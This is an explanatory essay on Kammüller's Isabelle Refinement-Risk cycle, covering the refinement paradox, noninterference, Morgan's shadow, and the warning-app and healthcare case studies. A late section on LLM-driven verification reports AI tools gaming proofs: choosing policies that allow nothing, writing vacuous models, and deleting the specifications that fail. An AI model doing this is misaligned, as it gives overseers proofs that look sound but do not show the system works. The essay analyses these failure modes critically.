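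By the theorem's contrapositive, if EF *E*(*s*) is false in *K*, then EF *s* is false in *K′*. A stronger result, which covers every initial state, follows from the definition of the relation and doesn't need the extra condition. Suppose AG *f* holds in *K*, and let *t* be any reachable state of *K′*. Then *K* can reach *E*(*t*) from one of its initial states, so *E*(*t*) is in *f*. Every safety property of this form therefore carries over to *K′*. For example, if the door is shut in every reachable state of *K*, it is also shut in every reachable state of *K′*.

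### What the map forgets

A property can carry over only if the abstract model can express it. Suppose the concrete safe keeps a log of the numbers people dial, and the abstraction map sends both "locked, log private" and "locked, log read by the thief" to *locked*. The abstract proof that the door stays shut still holds, but it doesn't show that the log stays private. If reading the log let the thief open the door, the concrete safe could reach a state that maps to *open*, and the refinement proof would fail. Kammüller therefore warns in the 2020 paper that analysts may find new attacks on a refined system despite the security already proved.

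The relation can also hold when the concrete system takes steps in an order that the abstract one doesn't allow. Kammüller presents it as an extension of trace refinement, in which every trace, or sequence of steps, of the concrete system must also be a trace of the abstract one, but its definition requires less. For example, suppose an abstract safe can go from *locked* to *open* or from *locked* to *alarm*, and its bolt jams once the alarm sounds. In the concrete version the bolt doesn't jam, so the safe can also go from *alarm* to *open*. The relation holds because the abstract safe can reach every state that the concrete one can, even though only the concrete safe can open after the alarm has sounded.

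Kammüller's simpler test would catch this, because the abstract safe has no step from *alarm* to *open*. Developers who care about order should use that test where they can. They can also record in the state whether the alarm has sounded and have the abstraction map preserve that record. "The door never opens after an alarm" then becomes an ordinary AG formula and carries over like any other.

### How this differs from the refinement calculus

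Both kinds of refinement let developers remove possible outcomes, but they guarantee different things. A weakest precondition guarantees that the program finishes and achieves its goal, so a program that runs forever can't refine Morgan's square-root specification. Under Kammüller's relation, a safe that stays in *locked* forever refines every safe that can start in *locked*, even though it keeps out the owner as well as thieves. Refinement can also destroy some secrecy properties.

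A refined program must work from at least as many starting states as the original, whereas a refined Kripke structure may have fewer initial states. Kammüller's relation is closer to the weakest *liberal* precondition, which does not require the program to terminate. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) recommends this precondition for conditions that one wants to avoid or maintain, and AG formulas express such conditions.

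### Whose choice it is

Removing possible behaviors from a system can make it worse for its users. Suppose one vending machine lets the customer choose between soda and water, and another makes the choice itself. Replacing the first with a machine that sells only soda takes away the customer's choice, while replacing the second does no harm because its customers already had to accept soda. In both cases the new machine's traces are a subset of the old one's, because a trace records what happened but not who decided it.

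Back and von Wright build this distinction into their calculus. Suppose *x* is 0 and someone must add 1 or 2 to it. If the client chooses, the client can make *x* equal 1 or 2, as needed. If someone else chooses, the client can be sure only that *x* will be one or the other. Back and von Wright call the client's side the angel and the other side the demon. Removing one of the demon's options is a refinement, but removing one of the angel's generally isn't.

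CSP, a language for describing communicating processes, similarly distinguishes external choice, which the environment makes, from internal choice, which the system makes. As Kammüller explains, the two have the same traces, so CSP also has a finer comparison based on failures. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the process can refuse next. The machine that lets the customer choose can refuse neither drink, while the one that chooses for itself can refuse either. A soda-only machine refuses water, so under this comparison it refines only the machine that chooses for itself.

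Stock and colleagues apply the failures comparison to Event-B, whose standard obligations do not ensure that a refined machine keeps all the choices of the original. They compare refusals only in states where none of the newly added events can happen. Comparing them in every state would be too strict because, after receiving a coin, the abstract vending machine can sell a drink at once, but the concrete one has to wait for a selection. Their tool runs the check automatically and shows developers a counterexample if the check fails.

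Kammüller points out that Isabelle's logic is expressive enough to model refusals too. But the refinement relation doesn't use them, so it doesn't distinguish between restricting the system and restricting its environment, which in a security analysis includes the attacker. Deleting the bribe from the model of the safe counts as a refinement whether the manufacturer has divided the combination between two people or has merely assumed that thieves don't offer bribes. The privacy proof for Kammüller's final model of a coronavirus warning app also depends partly on limits on when people may move from one place to another, which a phone app can't enforce. The manufacturer of the face-recognition lock can restrict how the network's output affects the bolt, but not what a burglar holds up to the camera.

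## Which security properties can refinement destroy?

A refinement can preserve every AG formula that developers have proved and still leak a secret. Suppose a program stores a secret bit *h* and must output one bit, which can be either value and does not depend on *h*. "Output *h*" is a legal refinement of "output any bit", because *h* is always 0 or 1 and the specification allows both. But anyone who sees the refined program's output learns *h*, which the original program's output did not reveal.

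Programming theorists call this the refinement paradox. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob showed in 1989 that an implementation can consistently refine a specification and still lose its information-flow security. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. The specification "output any bit", for example, doesn't mention secrecy. Still, if developers prove that a design keeps a secret and then refine it, the refined version may not keep that secret.

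### Why deleting runs can reveal a secret

The first program has four possible runs, which are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) when written as pairs of *h* and the output. An observer who sees the output 0 can't tell whether *h* is 0 or 1, because both (0, 0) and (1, 0) are possible. The refinement deletes (0, 1) and (1, 0), after which the output 0 means that *h* is 0. The first program also allowed both remaining runs, but the secret was safe only because the other two were possible as well.

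The program has lost noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on secret data. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties from hyperproperties to explain why refinement treats noninterference differently from an AG formula. A trace property can be checked on each run separately, so deleting runs never breaks it, whereas a hyperproperty concerns the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties refinement always preserves are exactly the subset-closed ones, meaning that if a set of runs has the property, so does every subset of it.

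Not all definitions of noninterference are subset-closed. Generalised noninterference, a possibilistic version, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. If each run is written as (secret input, public event), a system with the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must also have (0, 1), and a refinement that deletes (0, 1) breaks the property. Observational determinism forbids any pair of runs that look the same to the observer at the start but different later. Deleting runs can't create such a pair, so refinement preserves this version.

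Observational determinism is an example of a 2-safety property, one that two finite runs are always enough to refute. All such properties are subset-closed.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that the confidentiality proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, make all observable behaviour deterministic in the specification, so that refinement has no visible choice left to resolve. This is possible only if the specification can show all the information that the kernel's decisions depend on.

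Leaks of this kind don't require a malicious programmer. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program whose threads share a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. If each stack operation happens in a single step, no way of scheduling the threads can force a public variable to equal the secret one. If the program instead uses a published concurrent stack that correctly refines the single-step one, some way of scheduling the threads can force the two to be equal.

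### Robustness, fairness and privacy

Several properties that people want from learned components compare one input with another. The table shows what happens to these properties when a refinement only removes runs.

| Property | What it requires | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every input close to one given input gets the same label as that input | Yes |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs that are close together get outputs that are close together | Yes |
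| Individual fairness | Two people who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or race, get the same decision | Yes |
| Possibilistic secrecy | Whatever the secret data are, the same outputs remain possible | No |
| Differential privacy | Changing one person's data changes the probabilities of the outputs only slightly | Only if refinement takes probabilities into account |

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify local robustness as a safety property. The input and its label are fixed, so a single run that produces a different label violates it. Global robustness has no fixed input, so a violation takes two runs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) classifies both global robustness and global fairness as 2-safety properties.

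The "yes" in the table helps only if the abstract specification already has the property. "Approve or reject the loan" is not individually fair, because it allows a bank to approve one applicant and reject another who differs only in gender. A fair specification would have to determine each decision from the non-sensitive features alone, and nobody knows how to write that down for a learned component.

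Developers can get around this by modelling two copies of the network. Clarkson and Schneider proved that every 2-safety property of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two copies running in parallel. The abstract model of the pair can receive two applications that differ only in gender and give any decision, as long as both copies give the same one. The requirement that the two decisions are equal is then an AG formula, which Kammüller's refinement preserves.

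Somebody still has to prove that two copies of the real network refine this abstract pair. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that earlier researchers could not verify the individual fairness of any of the 25 classifiers they tried. They found 19 unfair and could not decide the other 6. Zhang and Sun propose to start from a network that is provably fair, though probably useless, and train it with updates that preserve fairness. This resembles stepwise refinement because every step preserves a proved property. But the new network doesn't refine the old one, since training changes its answers.

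A limit on the average error rate is not subset-closed. If a refinement removes the runs on easy inputs, the average error rate over the remaining runs rises, even though the network makes no new mistakes.

Privacy is harder to classify because it often depends on random noise. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) explains that a program is differentially private if the probability distributions of its outputs are close for any two databases that differ in one person's data. Suppose a hospital publishes its number of patients after randomly adding −1, 0 or 1. If it publishes 42, the true number could be 41 or 42, so the figure doesn't reveal whether one particular patient was there. If a refinement relation compares only possible outcomes, a developer can refine this program into one that always adds 0 and therefore publishes the exact number.

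To prevent this, the specification must fix the probabilities of the noise, and refinement must preserve them. Kammüller's relation does not mention probabilities, although the same Isabelle framework has a probabilistic version of noninterference for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. If the specification also leaves some choices open, the privacy claim must state which ways of resolving them it covers. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) provides a logic for such claims, but checking them is undecidable in general. A claim that covers every way of resolving the choices remains true when a refinement rules some of them out.

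Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, so the hospital can change how it rounds or displays the noisy number without weakening the guarantee, as long as the new code doesn't read the patients' records again.

### Morgan's shadow

Another solution is to allow fewer refinements. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, divides a program's variables into a visible part *v* and a hidden part *h*, and adds a "shadow" *H*. This is the set of values that *h* could have, as far as an observer who knows the program can tell. Each instruction changes the shadow by a fixed rule:

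- Choosing *h* from {0, 1, 2, 3} sets *H* to {0, 1, 2, 3}.
- *v* := *h* mod 2 reveals whether *h* is even, so *H* shrinks to {0, 2} or {1, 3}.
- *v* := 0 then leaves *H* unchanged, because the observer has already seen the earlier value of *v*.
- *v* := *h* shrinks *H* to a single value.

Under Morgan's definition, every outcome of the refined program must match an outcome of the original with the same *v* and *h*, and its shadow *H* must contain the original outcome's shadow. Refinement can therefore enlarge the shadow but never shrink it. This rules out the paradox, because "choose *v*" leaves *H* unchanged, while *v* := *h* shrinks it to a single value.

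Morgan shows that ordinary refinement forces us to assume that the observer remembers every earlier value of *v*. Suppose the observer saw only the final value, so that *v* := *h* followed by *v* := 0 kept *h* secret. Now suppose a third instruction chooses any value for *v*. Since it overwrites *v*, a developer may delete *v* := 0 as redundant, and then refine "choose any value for *v*" to "leave *v* unchanged". Only *v* := *h* remains, which reveals *h*. Both changes are routine and involve only the visible variable, so forbidding them would make refinement impractical.

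A similar argument shows that the method must assume the observer can see which branch the program takes. Choosing *h* from {0, 1} in one step therefore hides its value, but branching to either *h* := 0 or *h* := 1 reveals it. Developers who use this method must defend against a stronger observer than they may ever face.

The shadow also ignores how likely each value is. An observer who is 99% sure that *h* is 1 still has the shadow {0, 1}. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) therefore replaces the sets with probabilities and allows a refinement to reduce, but not increase, what an attacker can deduce. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) uses an order of this kind for privacy. Suppose an observer gives a secret bit a 50% chance of being 1, and a noisy output changes this to 25% or 75%. An output that changes it only to 40% or 60% is a secure refinement of the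 first output.

### The flight radar

Attack-tree analysis can't search for these leaks directly, because an attack tree's goal is a set of states and the leaks appear only when one compares runs. Kammüller formalised the Refinement-Risk cycle in a library called the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure framework (IIIf). In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) acknowledges that the cycle does not preserve noninterference and adapts Morgan's shadow to address the problem.

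In the example, a website shows aircraft on a grid. Some locations are secretly critical, and planes fly around them. Eve, the observer, sees the planes and their routes and knows how the system works. If a plane should fly from (3, 3) to (3, 4) but appears at (4, 4), Eve learns that (3, 4) is critical. Kammüller's repaired model shows the plane at (3, 4) and records its real position in a secret field.

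Kammüller proved in Isabelle that the repaired model has noninterference in the following sense. If two states look the same to Eve and the first can step to a new state, then the second can reach some state that looks the same as that new one. Attempting the proof brought out the conditions it needs:

- Both states must be reachable from the same initial configuration.
- The map, the planes' public positions and their routes must have the same security level.
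- The critical locations and real positions must share a higher level.
- Eve must have access only to the public level.

A refinement then adds each plane's speed to the website. The speed is the horizontal plus the vertical distance of the plane's last move, calculated from its real positions. Eve now sees a plane move one square north at a speed of 2 and can infer that it made a detour. The abstraction map deletes the speed, so the new system still refines the old one, but it no longer satisfies noninterference.

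Unlike the leak in the "output any bit" example, this one can occur without removing any runs. The speed is new information that the abstraction map discards, like the safe's log of dialled numbers, so even subset-closed properties such as robustness and fairness may not extend to it. For example, a bank's network might still give equal decisions to two applicants who differ only in gender, but a confidence score that developers add later might differ between them.

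Kammüller gives each location a shadow, which starts as {True, False} because Eve doesn't know whether the location is critical. In the leaky model, the shadow shrinks to {False} when a plane flies straight through and to {True} when a plane detours. In the repaired model, it never shrinks from Eve's point of view. Since the shadow is part of the state, "every shadow is complete" (that is, equal to {True, False}) can be written as an AG formula, and an attack tree can have an incomplete shadow as its goal.

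Kammüller's theorem is that if the abstract system never changes its shadow, neither does the concrete one, under three conditions:

1. The concrete system refines the abstract one.
2. The abstraction map is compatible with the shadows. If one maps the shadow of any concrete state, the result is the shadow of the corresponding abstract state.
3. The map is injective on the shadow, so it never sends two different shadows to the same one.

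The version with public speeds fails the second condition, because its shadow shrinks while the abstract one stays complete. The theorem's guarantee also comes mostly from this condition. If the abstract shadow never changes, compatibility already implies that the mapped concrete shadow never changes, so developers have to examine the new system for leaks to establish compatibility. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) explicitly includes a similar requirement in its definition of secure refinement, under which the conditions that imply noninterference must hold for the concrete system whenever they hold for the abstract one.

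The third condition was wrong in the 2024 version, which required the map to be injective on the abstract shadow. The last step of the proof needs the map to be injective on the concrete shadow. The difference matters when a refinement adds a secret, such as a mark for flights with important passengers. The map deletes the new secret's shadow, so comparing it with the abstract system wouldn't show it shrinking. Kammüller originally said the theorem covered this example, but has since corrected the condition and now says it doesn't, even though the refinement is secure. *On compositional information flow aware refinement* also finds that a refinement that adds secrets doesn't automatically preserve noninterference.

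Isabelle has checked only part of this work. That part includes the theorem that every attack on a refined system has a counterpart in the abstract one, and the noninterference proof for the repaired flight radar. Kammüller also states the repaired model's shadow invariant as an Isabelle theorem. The proof that this invariant is equivalent to noninterference and the proof of the secure refinement theorem are on paper.

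Kammüller could not formalise a general definition of the shadow in the framework, because the definition depends on the components of each system. The modeller therefore has to write the rules for shrinking the shadow by hand. If the modeller of the new website forgets that speeds reveal detours, the shadow stays complete and Isabelle will accept a proof of the invariant for a system that leaks.

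## How does attack-tree analysis steer refinement?

The rules of refinement let developers check a step once they have chosen it, but they don't help with the choice. Kammüller thinks this gap has held back the use of formal refinement. The Refinement-Risk cycle (RR-cycle) fills it with attack trees, and one round goes like this:

1. The developers describe the system as a Kripke structure and write down a global policy, a property that every reachable state should have.
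2. They negate the policy. The set *s* of states that violate it becomes the goal at the root of an attack tree.
3. If they find a valid tree, EF *s* holds, and the steps of the tree trace a path to the violation.
4. They change the model so that this path disappears, and prove that the new model refines the old one. The change may replace a data type, fuse two actions into one or add a condition to an action.
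5. They go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop when they can prove that the policy holds in every reachable state.

Many refinements will exclude a given attack. Deleting every transition, for example, would count as a refinement and block any attack that needs a transition. Choosing a change people would accept still takes judgement.

Each round also needs a new analysis, because the attack on the old model may still work on the new one. The attack trees only guide the search, and the assurance comes from the AG formula that the developers prove in the last step.

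### Eve follows Bob to the shop

Kammüller's main worked example is the Corona-Warn-App, a German contact-tracing app from 2020. Phones with the app broadcast temporary identifiers over Bluetooth and store the identifiers they receive. A user who tests positive can upload data that lets other phones check whether they were near that user's phone. The identifiers contain no names, and the policy is that an attacker must not be able to link an identifier to a person.

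The model has two places, a pub and a shop. Alice, Bob and the attacker Eve start in the pub, and Charly and David start in the shop. In the first version, each phone has one fixed identifier from 1 to 5, with 1 for Alice, 2 for Bob and 5 for Eve. People can *move* to the other place or *get*, which means noting who is present and which identifiers the phones there are broadcasting. A Bluetooth signal doesn't reveal whose phone sent it, so a *get* yields every possible pair of a person and an identifier, which is nine pairs in the pub at the start.

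Eve does a *get* in the pub, follows Bob to the shop and does another *get* there:

| Place | People present | Identifiers present |
|---|---|---|
| Pub, at the start | Alice, Bob, Eve | 1, 2, 5 |
| Shop, after Bob and Eve arrive | Bob, Charly, David, Eve | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Only Bob and Eve were in both places, and only identifiers 2 and 5 appeared in both. Eve knows that 5 is her own, so 2 must be Bob's. The model represents this inference by intersecting Eve's sets of pairs from different places and removing the pairs that contain Eve's name. If exactly one remaining pair contains a given identifier, Eve has identified its owner.

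Kammüller proves EF *s* by writing the attack as a chain of base attacks under an AND node, which avoids manually exploring the state space in Isabelle.

### Two refinements of the identifiers

The obvious weakness is that the identifiers never change. In the real protocol, each phone derives a day's identifiers from a secret daily seed and uses each one for *L* minutes, so it needs 24 × 60/*L* of them a day, or 96 if *L* = 15. The first refinement replaces each fixed identifier with a list and a counter that points to the current entry. A *put* action advances the counter. The abstraction map sends every identifier to the root of its owner's list, so the abstract model still has one identifier per person.

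Kammüller proved that the new model refines the old one, which took a good deal of work on invariants, but the same attack tree was still valid. Kammüller calls this surprising, but it follows simply from the *put* action being optional. Bob's phone may broadcast the same identifier in the shop as in the pub, and then Eve sees exactly what she saw before. The first refinement was still useful, because without it the model could not express the defence that the second one adds.

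The second refinement fuses the two actions, so a person who moves gets a new identifier in the same step. Eve now sees one identifier for Bob in the pub and a different one in the shop, and her two sets of pairs have nothing in common. This is a proper refinement because one step of the new model can correspond to a move followed by a *put* in the old one. As Kammüller notes, the dangerous state in which Bob has arrived but still has the old identifier no longer exists.

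A real phone can reach a state that the model excludes, because the protocol changes identifiers on a timer, whatever the owner is doing. If the timer runs for 15 minutes, Bob can leave the pub just after a change and broadcast the same identifier in the shop for most of that time, which gives Eve plenty of opportunity for a second *get*. The real app therefore doesn't refine the model, and theorems about the model don't carry over to the app. This refinement step would be justified only if the phone detected every change of place and switched identifiers before anyone nearby could receive a signal.

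The definition as printed also has a problem. A move puts Bob's next identifier into the set of identifiers present in the new place but doesn't advance the counter on Bob's phone, so a second move uses the same identifier again. Eve can follow Bob to the shop, do a *get*, follow him back to the pub and do another, and the two observations will share an identifier. Advancing the counter with each move would fix this.

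### Nobody leaves the pub

Kammüller then found another attack on the second model. If Alice is alone with Eve, a single *get* is enough, because any identifier that isn't Eve's must be Alice's.

This attack was already possible in the first model, where Bob leaves the pub, Eve does a *get*, and Alice is identified in two steps. The original attack tree omitted it but was still valid, because a valid tree can always omit attacks. The attempt to prove the policy for the whole model eventually revealed the omission.

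The third refinement adds two conditions. Nobody may move to a place with fewer than three people in it, and nobody may leave a place with fewer than four. Kammüller could then prove the final theorem, an AG formula meaning that, in every reachable state, Eve cannot link any identifier to a single person.

Three people start in the pub and two in the shop. Nobody can leave either place because each has fewer than four people, so if the third model keeps these starting positions, nobody can ever move. Eve can still do a *get* in the pub, but every identifier she records there could belong to Alice or to Bob. The theorem is true because the refinement has stopped all movement. With two places, at least seven people are needed before anyone can move.

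Suppose four people start in the pub and three in the shop. People can now move one at a time. With the printed definition, Eve can again identify Bob once she and Bob have each moved twice, as long as other people's moves keep the numbers high enough. If the developers correct the counter, this attack fails and the policy appears to hold.

Even then, a phone app can't enforce the two conditions. A company can forbid its staff to be alone in a server room, but an app can only advise Alice not to be alone in a pub with Eve.

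The policy and the model also leave out some things that Eve could do:

- **Guessing.** With three people present, each identifier has two possible owners besides Eve, so a guess is right half the time. The policy forbids only certainty.
- **Remembering.** Each *get* overwrites Eve's earlier record for the same place. Suppose Alice and Eve stay in the seven-person version's pub while the other two people there swap with people from the shop, one after the other. If Alice's phone keeps its identifier, Alice is the only person besides Eve, and Alice's identifier the only one besides Eve's, to have been there throughout. An attacker with a notebook would work this out, but the Eve in the model has forgotten the first observation. Morgan's argument that refinement must assume an observer who remembers everything applies here too.
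- **Reading published seeds.** The model has no server and no action for reporting an infection. In the design that the Corona-Warn-App adopted, the system publishes the daily seeds of infected users, and from a seed anyone can compute that day's identifiers. Eve could then tell that two different identifiers, one from the pub and one from the shop, came from the same phone. Following Bob would work again, and it would work against someone who had just tested positive.

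The third omission is the most serious, because Kammüller names the identification of infected people as one of the attacks that the case study is about. A further round of the cycle could address it by adding the server to the model. But the new model would allow observations that the old one doesn't, so it would refine the old one only if the abstraction map discarded them. Otherwise, the developers would first have to make the abstract model more permissive.

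### When is the cycle finished?

Kammüller defines a predicate in Isabelle that is meant to express when the cycle may stop. For an abstract model *K*, a refined model *K′* and a set *s* of bad states, the paper prints it as follows:

```
RR_cycle K K′ s  ≡  ∃ E.  K ⊢ EF E(s)  ∧  K ⊑_E K′  ⟶  ¬ (K′ ⊢ EF s)
```

In words, there is some map *E* such that, *if* the attack is possible in *K* and *K′* refines *K* under *E*, *then* the attack is impossible in *K′*. The intended meaning is evidently that the attack is possible in the old system, *K*, and that the new system, *K′*, is a refinement of *K* in which the attack is impossible.

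As printed, however, the formula is much weaker. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the formula requires only that some map makes the whole statement true, so a map under which *K′* does not refine *K* is enough. For the warning app, *E* could send every concrete state to the abstract state in which Bob is already in the shop. That isn't the initial state of *K*, so *K′* does not refine *K* under this map, and the predicate is true whatever Eve can do in *K′*. It would therefore hold for the second model, in which Alice can still end up alone with Eve.

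Kammüller reports that the attempt to verify the predicate for the second model fails. Presumably this refers to an attempt with the actual refinement map and not with an arbitrary one. A safer definition would take the map as an input and join its requirements with "and":

- *K′* refines *K* under *E*, and
- AG holds in *K′* for the set of states outside *s*.

The AG formula is better than the negated EF formula because it also covers models with several initial states. Replacing "there is some map" with "for every map" would not be enough, since the printed implication would then hold whenever no map made *K′* a refinement of *K*.

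None of this affects the final theorem about the warning app, because Kammüller states it directly as an AG formula about the third model and doesn't derive it from the predicate.

### The healthcare system

The RR-cycle first took shape in a case study on monitoring Alzheimer's patients. Sensors at home and a smartphone send a patient's data to a server in the cloud, where the hospital can read them. Kammüller, in *Combining Secure System Design with Risk Assessment for IoT Healthcare Systems*, a workshop paper from 2019, went through four iterations:

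| Model | Attack | Next refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Home, phone, cloud and hospital | Eve reads data in the cloud | Label each data item with its owner and permitted readers |
| Labelled data | Eve processes an item and makes herself its owner | Allow only functions that leave the labels unchanged |
| Label-preserving functions | Eve enters Bob's data as her own | Record every item in a blockchain, a ledger shared by all parts of the system |
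| Blockchain | Eve is an insider who impersonates the ledger's controller | Replace the controller with a consensus procedure |
| Blockchain with consensus | None known yet | |

The goal changed during refinement in the healthcare study, whereas the bad states in the warning app stayed essentially the same, though the process otherwise seems similar. The first healthcare policy allowed only the patient and the doctor to perform *get* in the cloud. After the first refinement, Eve could still perform *get*, but she received only data whose labels permitted it. Kammüller comments that the old attack no longer matters because the policy changes.

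That was a sensible decision, because the first policy protected the data crudely and labels protect it better. But it means an attack can lead developers to change the policy as well as the system, and the proof obligations of the RR-cycle cover only the system. If developers may redefine what counts as an attack, somebody should check that the new policy is at least as good for the patient as the old one.

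The table's last entry, "none known yet", is also much weaker than a theorem because it only reports the result of a search. A year later, Kammüller formalised the refinement relation and applied it to the same design, which exposed subtle errors in the 2019 specification that made a secure refinement impossible. Formally specifying the 2019 model in Isabelle had not prevented these errors. Kammüller found them only when trying to prove how one version related to the next, which is good evidence for doing the refinement proofs rather than just listing the versions.

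In the 2023 workshop paper *Introducing distributed ledger security into system specifications with the Isabelle RR-cycle*, Kammüller then judged the earlier blockchain model inadequate and restarted the cycle after the second iteration. The new ledger is a function that maps each data item to one label and the set of places where the item is stored, so no item can have two labels.

The policy for this round required all copies of the same data to have the same label. Kammüller reports that the cycle now terminates with a proof of privacy. As printed, the final theorem is that in every reachable state, for all data items *d* and *d′*, if *d* = *d′* then the ledger's entry for *d* equals its entry for *d′*.

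This is true of every function, because equal inputs give equal outputs, so the proof doesn't depend on any fact about the patient, the cloud or Eve. If someone changed the model so that Eve could overwrite Bob's label with her own, each item would still have exactly one label, and the theorem would still hold. The protection in the new model comes from the rule for *put*, which lets people add a new location for an item only if the ledger already lists them as the item's owner. It would be useful to have a theorem that used this rule, such as one proving that no item ever changes owner. Kammüller had stated a theorem of that kind in 2019, for the model with label-preserving functions.

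The rule also creates two problems. As printed, it prevents anyone from using *put* to enter a new measurement, because the ledger has no owner for it yet. And if a data item is just a number, two patients with the same pulse must share one entry and therefore one owner. Developers could solve both problems, for example by giving each measurement a unique identifier and adding a rule for new entries. But Eve's attack began at the rule for new entries, so they would have to analyse that rule again.

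Kammüller acknowledges that Eve can still put data in the cloud after the refinement. The formal goal of the attack in this round was a state in which Eve is permitted to do so, and such states are still reachable. The change, again, is in which consequence of that permission counts as an attack.

An alternative is to compare the old and new systems only by what an attacker can achieve in each. Some researchers do this with attack-defence trees, which add the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree. The approach suits maintenance, when developers change a system that is already secure and need to know whether the change has weakened it. A new feature usually adds behaviour, so the modified system rarely refines the old one in Kammüller's sense, but the change may still let attackers achieve nothing new. However, the comparison covers only the attacks in the tree.

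### Handing the work to language models

The healthcare study took from 2019 to 2023 to reach a final theorem, and much of that time must have gone into writing models and proofs. Language models can now do a large part of that writing.

In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns requirements in ordinary English into a chain of Event-B models, each refining the last. Language models assign each requirement to a level, write the model for each level and propose repairs. Conventional provers and model checkers then test the result. If a proof fails, the system may change either the proof or the model, because the prover may be too weak or the model may be wrong.

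Wang and colleagues tested it on 27 systems with an average of 182 proof obligations each. It discharged 97.86% of the obligations and took about 74 minutes per system, far less time than specialists used to need. Compared with other ways of using language models for the task, its models covered 4.63% more of the requirements and fulfilled 18.01% more of them. However, an average system still had about four open obligations, and a single one leaves a refinement step unproved. Someone who needs a complete proof would want to know how many of the 27 systems had no open obligations.

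The same group defines a model as correct by construction if it covers every requirement and every obligation has a proof. A requirement counts as covered if it appears in the model as an invariant, a variant, an axiom or an event. An axiom is the right choice for facts about equipment, such as the size of a table. But if a requirement about what the system must *do* were written as an axiom, it would become an assumption that nobody has to prove.

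Other tools give the language model a narrower job. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that produces hardware descriptions, which engineers use to make chips. The language model only makes the design decisions, by filling in the blanks in a refinement law's template. A separate engine carries out the transformation, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks each step. This is close to Morgan's method, with the language model replacing the inventive developer. A bad choice can waste time but can't produce a design that violates the contract.

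There has been similar progress with Isabelle itself. *IsabeLLM* (2026) uses a language model to prove theorems about consensus protocols, the kind of mechanism that Kammüller's healthcare study reached in its fourth iteration. An earlier version of the tool often undid its users' corrections and got stuck in a loop, so the new version gives the model a record of recent changes to preserve. It also adds relevant definitions and lemmas to the prompt. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents turn paper proofs about programming languages, some written by people and some by AI, into Isabelle proofs. The agents can edit files, search for known facts and call Isabelle's automatic provers, much as a human user would.

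Kammüller has taken up these tools too, in an October 2026 conference paper on extending the Isabelle framework with generative AI for refinements. An automated RR-cycle would also need a component that looks for attacks, since Event-B Agent works from requirements rather than an attacker's goals. Language models can already draft attack trees, and Kammüller's executable validity test can check them against a finite model. A program could thus alternate between proposing attacks and proposing refinements, and stop when Isabelle accepts a proof of the policy.

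### When the theorem is the wrong one

Such a program would tend to choose a policy that lets little or nothing happen in the pub, because policies with fewer transitions are easier to prove and the search stops at the first accepted proof. Isabelle checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but logic can't determine whether those definitions describe the intended system.

Wang and colleagues give an example of this from an earlier tool, PAT-Agent. The task was to model a search for the smallest value of a function. PAT-Agent's model set the current value to 3 at the start and never changed it, and it let the search stop only if the current value was the minimum. A model checker accepted the model because the search never stops with a wrong answer. But the search can stop only when the minimum is 3. GPT-5's model had the opposite fault and could stop with any answer.

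Event-B Agent avoided both errors by starting with an abstract model that leaves out the scanning and has one event that may stop only with a correct answer. The next model adds the scanning, and the refinement proof ensures that it can't stop with a wrong answer. This is a good use of refinement because a person can check the short abstract model by reading it. Refinement doesn't by itself guarantee that the search ever finishes, so developers need a separate proof of that.

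The risk is greater when a language model writes the specification too. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (2026) describes a common procedure in which the model generates candidate specifications from a program, a verifier tests them, and the process repeats until verification succeeds. Some tools handle a failure by deleting the specifications that caused it. The remaining specifications are true of the program, but the deleted ones may have included the requirement that mattered. And because the candidates are based on the program, a bug can enter the specification as intended behavior.

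Two easy tests would catch many of these mistakes. The first is to put the attack back into the model. If the developers of the healthcare system let Eve overwrite Bob's label and can still prove the final theorem, then the theorem doesn't show that the label is protected. The second is to prove that the system can still do its job, using EF formulas such as "Bob can reach the shop" or "a patient can enter a new measurement". Kammüller's refinement doesn't preserve such formulas, so developers have to prove them again after every step. In the third model of the warning app, with the original starting positions, the formula about Bob would be false, and the developers would see at once that the two conditions on movement were too strict.

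A language model could run both tests after every refinement with little effort. Neither test would reveal that real phones change their identifiers on a timer, so somebody has to compare the refined model with the protocol to find that out.

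## What happened when the method was applied to machine learning?

Kammüller has applied the Isabelle framework to machine learning in two ways, neither of which refines a learned component. The first, from 2022, uses attack trees to find a rule that describes a classifier's decisions. The classifier in its examples is a small table. The second, from 2025, models a training procedure and defines privacy for it, but does not specify what the trained network computes.

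### Why did the bank refuse Bob?

*Explanation by Automated Reasoning Using the Isabelle Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2021) argued that a proof about a formal model is the most complete explanation possible. An attack tree explains an attack by listing the steps that lead to it, and a similar tree could explain a classifier's unwelcome decision. *Explanation of Black Box AI for GDPR related Privacy using Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm, the precondition refinement cycle (PCR cycle). The motive was partly legal, since Kammüller reads the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

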